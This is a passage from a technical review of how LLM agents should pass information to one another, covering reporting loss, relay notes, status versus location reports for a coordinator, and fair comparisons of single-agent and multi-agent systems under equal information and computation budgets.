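Probabilities can be a much worse message when the agents hold different evidence. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents who check an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer wanted, and the other knows which was delivered. Before they talk, each correctly assigns a probability of one half to a match, whichever connector it sees. As with the parity bits, exchanging these probabilities tells neither agent anything new, while exchanging the connector types shows whether the order is right.

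Chu and Shen separate three things that can go wrong. The format of the message may be unable to carry what the decision needs, the sender may pick the wrong facts, or the receiver may misuse facts that it has received. They measure the first by the reporting loss,

$$\Delta_P = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*),$$

where $U$ is all the private evidence, $S$ is what everyone knows, and $P^*$ is the list of the agents' exact posteriors. This is the logarithmic form of Theorem 8, with the posteriors as the message. For the connectors, it is one bit, or 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

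The reporting loss is zero if the private observations are independent once the target and the shared evidence are known. In a monitoring task, three agents had private sensor readings about a machine and also saw a shared inspection. Each agent's posterior already included the inspection, so combining all three would count it three times. The correct rule is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid S,U) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{logit} P_i^* - (n-1)\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid S),$$

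where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. With two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, this rule recovered the exact joint posterior for every pattern of readings. Its log loss was 0.440 nats, compared with 0.514 for a plain average of the probabilities.

The same rule failed on a longer order check that added capacity and temperature requirements. It was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying specifications was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported their local probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from the format. In a further task, Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss from 0 to 0.693 nats over nine settings. For the 27B model, the observed penalty stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated one.

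In an experiment on choosing which facts to send, one agent had a repair manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another had the error code to look up. Their messages could use 64 tokens in total. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other could send the one relevant entry, and both Qwen models were right in all 100 cases. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, a fixed rule that sent as many as would fit led to 74 right answers.

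When the models chose the entries themselves, they got 66 and 69 answers right. They did worse than the fixed rule partly because they sent fewer entries than the limit allowed. The advantage of asking first also depended on the format. When a program packed the whole manual into a code compact enough to fit in the 64 tokens, sending it at once gave the right answer in all 50 cases tested.

The third kind of failure, excess risk, appeared in a test with a 1,024-entry manual. The manual's compact form fitted into 256 tokens, so the final reader received every entry and the error code, but the 27B model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same messages and eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25. The three errors were therefore excess risk, because the messages already contained the information the model needed. Comparing only the final scores would have made them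 look like a communication failure.

Message records can also help explain failures that look like poor discussion. When the two agents took turns on the order check, the 27B model made seven errors in 60 cases. In all seven, at least one fact that Chu and Shen had listed as needed never reached the final reader, and the same model answered correctly when it was given all the facts. Most of the trouble came from how the token budget was divided. The first speaker was limited to 21 tokens and advised to send at most two facts, although three mattered.

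These tasks are small and artificial. A program copied the selected facts into the messages, so an agent could omit a fact but not misstate it, whereas an agent writing free text can do both. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied systems in which a small model summarises a long document and a larger one answers a question from the summary. Among the summaries that failed, 36 percent contained a wrong answer, 33 percent contained no answer, and 30 percent left out details needed for the answer.

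He et al. also estimated the mutual information between the document and its summary. On medical records, a summariser with 7 billion parameters led to 1.6 times the accuracy of one with 1.5 billion, and its summaries were much shorter. Results were generally better when summaries carried more information per token, so the measure is useful when the right answers are unknown. But Theorem 8 depends on information about the target, not about the document. An exact copy of the patch log carries 2.76 bits about the log, and the number of failures carries only 2.00, but both carry 0.59 bits about the patch.

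### Notes written from earlier notes

Agents that work for a long time often have to summarise evidence before they understand it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent could score from 0 to 5 on each attempt. Every attempt started from a different position, so only knowledge of the rules was worth passing on. For each game, the designer had written a note of at most 300 characters that contained all the rules.

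The main comparison was between one agent that made eight attempts and remembered everything, and a chain of eight agents that each made one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next. Two further chains separated the causes of the loss. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four attempts, on the ten games where its chain did worst.

| What the agent has before each attempt | Score |
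|---|---|
| Its own memory of all earlier attempts | 4.24 |
| The full record of other agents' attempts | 4.29 |
| A note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |

Replacing the agent made no measurable difference. Reducing the record to 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82, and basing each note on the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. The selection of games exaggerates both drops. Over all 56 games, the chain scored 0.64 points below the single agent, and writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 points of that gap.

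The chain formula doesn't apply directly here, because every attempt brings new evidence. The loss is more like the connector problem. An observation may mean nothing until a later one explains it, and a writer who leaves it out cannot know that it mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol kept a correct rule from one note to the next 89 percent of the time, but added a missing rule only 14 percent of the time.

The complete rules fit into 300 characters, so a writer who knew them would have had enough room. But early in a chain nobody knows the rules, and 300 characters may be too few for all the observations that might matter later. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss an ideal writer would have avoided. On the ten games, asking the writer to keep a list of confirmed, excluded and open points did not help (the chain scored 1.57, compared with 1.65 without the list), but allowing 1,500 characters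 raised the score to 3.83.

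## When the coordinator can return to the source records

Leaving a detail out of a message does less harm if the reader can look it up in the source. In the October revision of Ao and colleagues' paper, each specialist reports briefly on one local record, and the coordinator can then accept a penalty to open some of the records before choosing a plan. The quality of a report therefore depends on how much the coordinator still has to read.

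### What it costs to have the same information

Proposition 6 assumes the central decision maker gets all the evidence at no cost, but a real model has to read it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a 50,000-token record costs 40 cents, and reading 128 of them costs about $51. The 128 records contain 6.4 million tokens in total, far more than fit in a one-million-token context.

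Text that fits in the context window still uses up what Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls an "attention budget". In a transformer, every token can attend to every other token, so $n$ tokens have $n^2$ pairwise relationships, which helps explain why performance degrades as the context grows. Anthropic therefore has agents keep file paths, links or stored queries and load the material only when they need it. A sub-agent can also read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reads such findings and decides whether more research is needed. Multi-agent systems like this use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many.

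### Two reports of one bit

Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that has twelve appointments but regular capacity for only eleven, so it needs a free outside provider for any one of the twelve. Each appointment has its own record of providers, and the coordinator must keep reading these records until it can name a free provider or be certain that none is free.

Suppose each record covers six providers. With probability 0.4 none of them is free, and each has probability 0.1 of being the only one free. The specialist who reads the record can send one bit, which is either a location report (whether provider A is free) or a status report (whether any provider is free).

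| Report | Answer | Probability | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A is free | 0.1 | Assign A without reading |
| Location | A is not free | 0.9 | Open the record, with a 5 in 9 chance of finding a provider |
| Status | Someone is free | 0.6 | Open the record to get the name |
| Status | No one is free | 0.4 | Rule out the record |

The two reports are equally short and accurate. A location report is sometimes all the coordinator needs, but it usually leaves the coordinator unsure whether the record is worth opening. A status report resolves that uncertainty, but it can never supply a name because it is only one bit long.

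### Why other reports are unnecessary

There are many other ways to use one bit, such as reporting whether A, B or C is free. Theorem 2 of the revised paper proves that none of them is needed. If source $i$ can send $b_i$ different symbols, some jointly optimal design gives every source one of two forms:

- A location report names the provider if it is one of the $b_i - 1$ most likely ones. One remaining symbol covers both "another provider" and "none".
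- A status report has one symbol for "none", names the $b_i - 2$ most likely providers, and uses the last symbol for "some other provider".

The theorem requires the sources to be independent and each of their possible states to have a positive probability. A provider's contribution may depend on which appointment it serves but not on the provider's identity, and adding a provider must never make a feasible plan infeasible. Each read reveals the whole record and carries a penalty fixed in advance. The final decision must be correct in every state that the reports and reads leave possible.

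Other groupings are unnecessary. For example, a source might have three symbols, meaning "A or B", "C or D", and "E, F or none". The first two both show that someone is free without giving a name. They leave the coordinator with the same remaining work, because they differ only in the possible names, which have no bearing on the other sources. Merging the two groups therefore loses nothing and frees a symbol. Moving E and F into the merged group can only help, because the coordinator then knows whether anyone is free and could still act as it did before. The freed symbol can name A, which saves a read whenever A turns up. The three symbols now mean "A", "B to F" and "none", which is a status report.

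If no symbol stands for a group of free providers, the same steps lead to a location report. The argument holds whatever the other sources send, so we can apply it to each source in turn without raising the total cost.

The theorem leaves far fewer designs to search. Twelve sources with seven possible states each have about $4 \times 10^{21}$ combinations of one-bit reports. With only two forms to consider per source, $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations remain. If the sources are identical, only the number of status reporters matters, which leaves 13 designs.

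### When two resources have to match

Other groupings can be best when the identity of a resource matters. Suppose a technician and a room are each free in exactly one of 100 time slots, numbered 00 to 99, and a job needs both in the same slot. Two specialists can each report one digit, and the coordinator can then check whether the technician or the room is free in a given slot.

If both specialists report the tens digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are always enough. In both designs, each report narrows its own source from 100 slots to ten, so the reports' accuracy and length don't explain the difference in the number of checks.

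Theorem 1 gives the general limit for this problem. If the specialists can send $a$ and $b$ different symbols, both at least two, and the coordinator may make $q \ge 2$ checks, the largest number of slots for which it can always finish is

$$\max\{(q-1)\,ab,\;\; q(a+b-1)-1\}.$$

With $a = b = 10$ and $q = 2$, this is 100, so the design with two different digits is the best possible in the worst case, though not always on average. If the two calendars are unrelated, the tens digits usually differ, and the coordinator can see at once that no slot works. Reporting the same digit then takes about 0.64 checks on average, compared with 1.1 for different digits.

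### How many specialists should report status

Back at the service centre, let $p_0$ be the probability that a source has no free provider and $p_1$ the probability of its most likely provider. Suppose $h$ specialists already send one-bit status reports, and consider switching one more from location to status. The switch makes a difference only when none of the other location reports gives a name. It adds one read if the most likely provider is free, because the coordinator now has to look up the name. It saves one read if this source and the $h$ status sources are all empty, because the coordinator would otherwise have opened this record in vain. The expected change is therefore proportional to

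$$p_1 - p_0^{\,h+1}.$$

The switch pays as long as this is negative. With more symbols, let $\omega$ be the probability that a status report gives no name, and $\xi$ the probability of the one extra provider that a location report can name. The best number of status reporters when one unit is short is

$$h^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(p_0/\xi)}{\ln(\omega/p_0)} \right\rceil,$$

rounded up as shown and kept between 0 and the number of sources. For one-bit reports, $\omega = 1$ and $\xi = p_1$. With $p_0 = 0.4$ and $p_1 = 0.1$, values that Ao and colleagues use in their larger experiments, the fraction is 1.51, so two specialists should report status. These are the expected reads for the twelve appointments:

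| Status reporters | Location reporters | Expected reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.407 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.533 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.000 |

Identical specialists should therefore receive different instructions. The best number of status reporters stays at two as the number of appointments grows, because each additional location reporter gives the team another chance to get a name immediately. If the most likely provider is free with probability 0.3, one status reporter is enough.

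### Larger shortages and unequal records

With a larger shortage, the coordinator also has to decide which records to open next. Theorem 3 shows that for shared capacity and a fixed number of source types, it only needs to keep counts. For identical sources, let $r$ be the number of providers already named, $u$ the number known to be free but not named, and $a$ the number of sources that may or may not have one. If $d$ providers are needed and $q$ is the chance that an uncertain source has one, the expected number of further reads is

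$$V(a,u,r) = 1 + \min\big\{\,q\,V(a-1,u,r+1) + (1-q)\,V(a-1,u,r),\;\; V(a,u-1,r+1)\big\}.$$

It is zero when the plan is complete ($r \ge d$) or when no plan can exist ($a+u+r < d$). The minimum covers only the kinds of record still available. For 128 sources, a table of at most 366,145 entries replaces about $10^{108}$ possible states.

If the sources known to have a provider can cover the shortage, the coordinator does best to read only those. Otherwise it should start with the uncertain sources, because names from the certain ones would be useless if the plan turned out to be impossible.

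In one of their settings, 128 tasks are 32 units short, with the same probabilities as before.

| One-bit reports | Expected reads |
|---|---|
| Location from all 128 specialists | 34.560 |
| Status from all 128 specialists | 32.000 |
| Status from 44, location from 84 | 24.111 |

If every specialist reports location, the reports identify about 12.8 providers immediately. Finding the other 19.2 takes 34.56 reads, since only five in nine of the remaining records contain a provider. If every specialist reports status, every read finds a provider, but the coordinator has to look up all 32 names. In the mixed design, the location reports name about 8.4 providers, and the status reports mark about 26 records that are certain to contain another. That is usually enough to find the 24 or so still missing. The mixed design needs 24.65 percent fewer reads than the all-status design, which is the better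 of the two uniform designs. Adding a third symbol to each report lowers the expected reads to 9.528 and the number of status reporters to 24. Mixed roles were best in 87 of the 144 settings with identical sources.

Records can also differ in reading cost. In a system with 24 tasks, half the records have ten times the reading cost of the others, but a provider found in one of these high-cost records relieves two units of the shortage instead of one. With three symbols per report and a shortage of nine units, the design that minimises the coordinator's reading cost has an expected cost of 5.768. A design that minimises the number of reads has an expected cost of 11.599, because it sends the coordinator to the high-cost records. The specialists' own reading adds 132 in both cases, so the first design reduces the total by only about 4 percent.

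### Enumeration and trials with language agents

Ao and colleagues checked the theorems on 88 small problems with two to four sources. They evaluated all 207,632 permitted reporting designs. For each problem, the best design performed as well as the best combination of location and status reports, up to rounding error. The check supports the algebra and the code but involved no language model.

In the trials with LLM agents, each specialist read a service record written in ordinary prose and filled in both kinds of report. The coordinator received one of the two reports from each specialist. It had no reading algorithm and could ask for complete records.

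| Report design | Correct decisions | Mean cost of further reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Equal workloads and prices* | | |
| All location | 24 of 24 | 1.458 |
| All status | 24 of 24 | 1.583 |
| Joint design | 24 of 24 | 1.000 |
| *Unequal workloads and prices* | | |
| Joint design for lowest cost | 12 of 12 | 6.083 |
| One kind of report within each type | 12 of 12 | 5.833 |
| Design for fewest reads | 12 of 12 | 8.250 |

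With equal workloads, the joint design used 0.458 fewer reads per case than location reports (95 percent interval 0.208 to 0.750). With unequal workloads, it did worse than the simpler rule that gives every specialist of a type the same instruction. The theorem concerns the average over all possible cases, so this result doesn't contradict it. The joint design averages 3.901 and the simpler rule 4.029, where lower is better, and that difference is far too small to show up reliably in twelve cases.

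All 228 specialists filled in both reports correctly, and the coordinators' reading choices were optimal given what they knew. The trials therefore had almost no excess risk, and they don't show how the designs perform when specialists make mistakes. If a specialist wrongly reported that no one was free, the coordinator could reject a feasible plan without opening the record that would correct the error.

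### Reports chosen for an immediate answer

Ao and colleagues prove that choosing the reports that most often let the coordinator finish without opening a record can make the remaining cases take arbitrarily more work than they would under a better design. Their construction has $k^2$ sources and a shortage of one unit. Each source has a free provider with probability $1/k$, and that provider is equally likely to be any of $k^2$ candidates.

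| Sources | One-bit reports | Finished without reading | Expected reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All location | 9.5% | 9.1 |
| 100 | All status | 0.003% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | All location | 1.0% | 99.0 |
| 10,000 | All status | Almost never | 1.0 |

Location reports maximise the chance of finishing at once, but they hardly ever name anyone. The coordinator then has to search mostly empty records, which takes about $k$ reads. With status reports, it never needs more than one read. The ratio between the two read counts grows in proportion to $k$, without limit.

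Theorem 4 shows the same conflict when the coordinator has to answer one of several possible requests. Suppose the sources hold ten yes-or-no facts and the location of a backup, which could be in any of 1,024 places. The team can report ten bits before it knows the request. Each fact is requested with probability 0.095 and the backup with probability 0.05. If the coordinator must answer without checking the sources, the best report uses all ten bits for the facts, and the error rate is about 5 percent. Finding the backup can then take up to 1,023 checks. If the team instead uses the ten bits to report the backup's location, the coordinator can look up any requested fact with one check, but would be wrong 47.5 percent of the time without checking. If every answer must be correct, the coordinator needs an average of 25.6 checks per request with the facts and 0.95 with the location.

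Accepting a slightly higher immediate error rate doesn't solve the problem. In this example, any ten-bit report within 0.45 percentage points of the lowest immediate error rate still leaves at least 4 percent of all requests wrong after 100 checks. A benchmark that rewards answers made without another tool call would favour such reports without measuring the errors that remain after later checks.

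### A centre that can open the same records

A centre that can open the same records with the same penalty per read can copy everything the team does, so it can still do at least as well as the team when the loss includes that penalty. It can often do better. In the trials with equal workloads, the specialists read six records per case on average, and the joint design brought the total to seven. A centre that opened every record itself would have needed only six reads. It could also stop early. For the twelve appointments, opening records one at a time until it finds a provider takes 1.67 reads on average, whereas the team opens all twelve before its coordinator starts.

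Specialists save money only if their reading is much cheaper than the coordinator's. At 40 cents per record, a coordinator working alone on the 128 tasks would open about 53 records and pay $21.33. With the best reports, it would pay $9.64 for its own reading, so the specialists save money if they cost less than about 9 cents per record, under a quarter of the coordinator's price. For the twelve appointments, they would have to cost less than about 4 cents. Specialists can also read in parallel, which may justify a higher price if the decision is urgent.

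The case for specialists is clearest when the coordinator can't read every record. Suppose it can read only one of the twelve. Working alone, it finds a free provider 60 percent of the time and otherwise has to guess a name from another record, which raises its success rate to 64 percent. With twelve status reports it always succeeds, because one read is enough. The design with the lowest average number of reads, ten location and two status reports, can require up to ten, so a strict limit also changes which design is best.

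*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour to answer questions about long documents. The lead agent never sees the document. It sends queries to readers who each have one chunk, and uses their findings to write the next queries, so readers can go back to their chunks for information they first left out. With small models of 4 billion parameters, the system answered 84.6 percent of questions correctly on average across documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. When the same base model read everything itself, its accuracy fell from 80.5 percent on the shortest documents to 31.3 percent on the longest. The accuracy of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell only from 82.0 to 78.9 percent over the same range. The comparison favours the team somewhat, because its lead agent had special training for such questions and the models that read everything did not.

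Selective reading doesn't always require specialists with fixed roles. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long prompt outside the model's context and lets the model write code to inspect it and call itself on short excerpts. The method handled inputs more than ten times the size of the context window, at a cost comparable to that of the usual methods. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed frequently did better than a design with sub-agents, often at lower cost. It recommends sub-agents when a growing context measurably lowers performance, when tasks can run in parallel with contexts that can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent performs poorly because it has too many tools or conflicting instructions.

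## Comparisons with equal information and computation

Anthropic's multi-agent research system, described in June 2025, shows why a team's higher score is hard to interpret. By Anthropic's figures, such a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. It also retrieves different pages and spreads them over several contexts. Better answers could come from the extra text, the extra reasoning, the shorter contexts or the division of roles, and the final scores don't show how much each contributed.

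### What a fair test holds equal

In the March version of their paper, Ao and colleagues give two conditions for a fair test of architectures. The systems must receive the same exogenous signals, and the input to the final stage must have the same capacity in each system. Any additional search, tool output or larger shared workspace counts as a change in information. When a comparison doesn't control for both, they would attribute many of the gains reported for teams to differences in access to information.

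When two systems have different information, the gap between their expected losses combines a difference in Bayes risk with a difference in excess risk. Suppose a single agent is wrong about 15 percent of patches and a team about 9 percent, but the team's reviewer may run two more tests whenever the log is split. Those tests lower the Bayes risk from 10.4 to 5.8 percent, which accounts for 4.6 of the 6 points, and lower excess risk accounts for the other 1.4. Researchers don't know the Bayes risk on a real benchmark, so they can't separate the two differences afterwards and have to give both systems the same information beforehand.

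By Theorem 7, two systems that meet both conditions under common evidence have the same lowest attainable risk. Any advantage beyond a better choice of message must then come from lower excess risk, which often falls when a model reasons for longer. A fair test of roles therefore also needs equal computation. Computation can be measured in reasoning tokens, all generated tokens, input tokens, price or elapsed time, and these measures can favour different systems. In Anchan and Sen's ledger test, the multi-agent team generated more text on short ledgers, while the single agent reread far more on long ones.

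The first condition must be looser for agents with tools, because they choose what to look up and so receive different information. The systems should have the same tools and the same limit on calls, so that any advantage from asking better questions still counts in the comparison.

Equal capacity at the final stage isn't always appropriate either. For a developer, information lost in a handoff is a disadvantage of using a team, and a test that restricted the single agent to an equally short summary would hide it. Ao and colleagues measure this loss with relays of exam questions.

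### One agent against five designs

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same reasoning budget. They tested the systems on FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts in a chain. The models had no search tool, so every agent in a system had the same evidence, namely the question and whatever the model had learned in training.

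The budget limited thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, and excluded prompts and final answers. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call. The teams divided it among their members:

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| Sequential | A planner lists steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer |
| Subtasks | A planner lists independent parts, workers solve them in parallel, and an aggregator combines the results |
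| Roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all read the question, and an aggregator combines their outputs |
| Debate | Two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one |

Tran and Kiela tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The accuracies are averages over the eight combinations of model and question set.

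| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
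| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent has the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens or more. Its lead over debate, roles and the ensemble almost disappears at the largest budgets, while the sequential design stays about 4 points behind.

The budget was an upper limit, however, and the systems used very different shares of it. Qwen's results on FRAMES show how far apart they were:

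| System | Tokens used, limit 1,000 | Accuracy | Tokens used, limit 10,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 800 | 25.2% | 1,307 | 26.3% |
| Sequential | 889 | 22.5% | 1,808 | 25.8% |
| Debate | 1,000 | 22.8% | 4,061 | 24.0% |
| Roles | 999 | 24.0% | 4,850 | 27.1% |
| Ensemble | 1,000 | 21.0% | 5,571 | 26.3% |

With the higher limit, the ensemble needed more than four times as many tokens to reach the single agent's score. The near-ties at the bottom of the averages table are therefore between systems that used unequal computation, and they favour the single agent more than the scores alone indicate. The token count also excludes the prompts, which teams read several times.

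With the lower limit, computation was close to equal, but four role players sharing 1,000 tokens have only 250 each, which may cut off their reasoning before it reaches an answer. The ensemble's rise from 33.3 to 42.0 percent fits this explanation. At low token limits, the experiment compares one complete attempt with several truncated ones. That comparison is fair when the total number of tokens is fixed, but it doesn't show that dividing the work harms reasoning when tokens are plentiful.

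Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent with the sequential team question by question. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. When only the single agent was right, the team had usually drifted from the question, though in 23 of those cases the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final reply. When only the team was right, the single agent had usually explored too little. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question, which helped on some questions but hurt on more.

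### Exceptions and faulty budgets

At 100 tokens, four of the five designs beat the single agent on average, and debate led by 8 points. Most of this lead comes from the Gemini models; for Qwen and DeepSeek, whose token limits were exact, debate led by only about 2 points. Gemini's token budgets are approximate. The largest team advantage in the experiment was on FRAMES with a budget of 100, where the sequential team using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4 percent and the single agent 36.8. But the reported thinking tokens were 281 for the team and 84 for the single agent, so their computation was not equal.

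It can even be unclear which system used more computation. With a budget of 500 tokens on the same questions, Gemini's own count was 494 tokens for the single agent and 354 for the team, but the visible reasoning was about 373 tokens for the single agent and 620 for the team. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 1,687 thinking tokens but showed only about 359 tokens of text. If the visible text is a summary of longer reasoning, its length is a poor measure of computation. Tran and Kiela conclude that the requested budget is the only quantity they could control.

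They therefore added a version of the single agent whose prompt asked it to look for ambiguities and weigh several interpretations before answering. It makes a difference to the other main exception, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue:

| Requested budget | One agent | One agent, longer thinking | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.8% | 37.3% | 41.2% |
| 500 | 39.1% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.3% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
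| 2,000 | 41.2% | 44.9% | 44.8% |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.8% | 43.6% | 45.8% |

Debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget. The longer-thinking prompt closed the gap at 2,000 tokens and narrowed it at most other budgets, which suggests that the ordinary agent was stopping too early. At the 10,000-token budget, the reported token count for debate was 6,615, three times that of the longer-thinking agent. At 1,000, however, debate led by 3 points with a lower reported count than either single agent. Unless Gemini's count is wrong, that result doesn't fit a general rule that single agents win at equal computation. The error ranges are not much help because some look unreliable. For example, the printed 95 percent interval for debate at 10,000 is 46.1 to 47.7 percent, which excludes debate's actual score of 45.8.

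With no limit on thinking, the sequential team and the single agent scored almost the same on four of five Gemini versions, including the newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (49.1 percent for the single agent and 48.9 for the team). On the fifth, Gemini 2 Flash, the single agent led by about 4 points. Rewording the questions changed the scores but left the single agent ahead.

### Corrupted reasoning

The data processing argument for single agents relies on the assumption that a model makes full use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't. They had Qwen reason about MuSiQue questions with 1,000 thinking tokens, damaged the text of its reasoning, and had it answer from the damaged version.

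| Damage to the reasoning | One agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The multi-agent team overtook the single agent when 70 percent of the tokens were random and, less clearly, when 70 percent were masked. This happened because the single agent got worse, while the team's performance barely changed. Tran and Kiela suggest that a structured sequence of steps filters out misleading material.

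A simpler explanation may be that the team's workers still write step outputs for one another, which supply a little reasoning that the single agent lacks. These outputs are not damaged and do not count toward the thinking budget, so the workers have them even when their private reasoning is close to useless. That is the case both with 70 percent of the tokens replaced and with only 100 thinking tokens and no damage, and the scores are almost exactly the same. In the 100-token condition, the same model scored 20.0 percent alone and 22.0 percent as a team.

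These tests also provide little evidence about long contexts, because they damaged the model's own notes and left the question intact. Adding irrelevant sentences was the test closest to ordinary clutter, and it never reversed the ranking. The ledger test is better evidence that a growing context can make dividing the work worthwhile.

### Agents that use tools

Questions answered from memory don't test much of what teams are meant to do. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues studied agents that plan and act with tools. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and varied the model and how the agents were coordinated. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five architectures and three LLM families.

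According to Anchan and Sen's summary of the results, adding agents improved performance on some families of tasks but reduced it by up to 70 percent on sequential planning. A large loss is plausible there because each step depends on the one before, so splitting the plan gives the agents little to do in parallel and adds messages that use up the budget.

Single-agent performance was the best predictor, across the benchmarks, of whether a team would help. Above a certain level, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94 percent of validation configurations on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). Kim and colleagues present it as a practical selection rule rather than a universal law.

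The pattern fits the excess-risk account, since a single agent that makes few errors leaves few for a team to remove. But measurement noise could exaggerate it. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each attempts 50 tasks. Chance will typically move each score by about 7 points. When the single agent happens to score 57 percent, the team will still score 50 on average and appear to have lost 7 points. When the single agent scores 43, the team will appear to have gained 7. High baselines would then go with apparent losses even though the two systems are equally good. Measuring the baseline on one set of tasks and the team's gain on another would remove this effect.

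Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from measured features of the coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37 percent of the variation in scores, or 41 percent with a measure of ability based on the tasks themselves. It picked the best of the five architectures in 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. The model can be useful for choosing an architecture even though its predicted scores are often far off, because the choice requires only a correct ranking. It is most reliable for tasks like those it was fitted to, and the paper recommends it for choices within a domain.

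### Automated teams and an expert's team

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that design multi-agent teams automatically. DyLAN and MAS-Zero assemble a team for each question. ADAS and AFlow use a set of validation problems to search for a good workflow beforehand. MaAS and MAS-Orchestra train a controller that decides which agents or methods to use.

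The baseline was self-consistency, a majority vote over five answers from one model. The tests covered advanced mathematics (HLE-Maths), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), software repairs (SWE-Bench Lite) and difficult searches (BrowseComp-Plus). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Self-consistency generally matched or beat the automated teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

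This comparison didn't equalise computation, but the teams used more of it, and extra computation can hardly explain why they did worse. The result is therefore strong evidence against these six frameworks. The cost ratio is less certain, because the totals include the search for a workflow. A company that found a workflow once and used it on a million tasks would have a much lower search cost per task than a benchmark does.

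Teams did gain clearly on HLE-Maths with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues infer that a model must be fairly capable before it can benefit from complex coordination. This can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' threshold, above which coordination stops helping, because the threshold applies to the score on a particular task, and a capable model can still score low on very hard questions.

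Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the generated teams and found roles that duplicated one another and workflows that amounted to self-consistency. The designs also changed little from task to task. The frameworks had added agents without dividing the work usefully.

To check whether the benchmarks were unsuitable for teams, they built one that should suit teams. Each of its 588 test problems contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system must work out when each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, and which investor was first or last to do so. Suppose an investor has already made $100 and holds ten shares bought at $50 each. To reach a total profit of $300, the shares must rise to $70, and the system has to find the first day on which they did. The calculations for different investors don't depend on one another, so agents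 can do them in parallel, each seeing only the prices it needs.

The automated teams lost to self-consistency here too, but a team designed by the researchers did much better. Anchan and Sen report that it raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. One agent turns the problem into a structured list. For each investor, an extractor then finds the relevant prices, and a calculator works only from that extract. An ordinary program directs the agents and compares the investors' dates at the end. The design didn't help GPT-4o in the same way, apparently because that model couldn't do the individual steps reliably enough.

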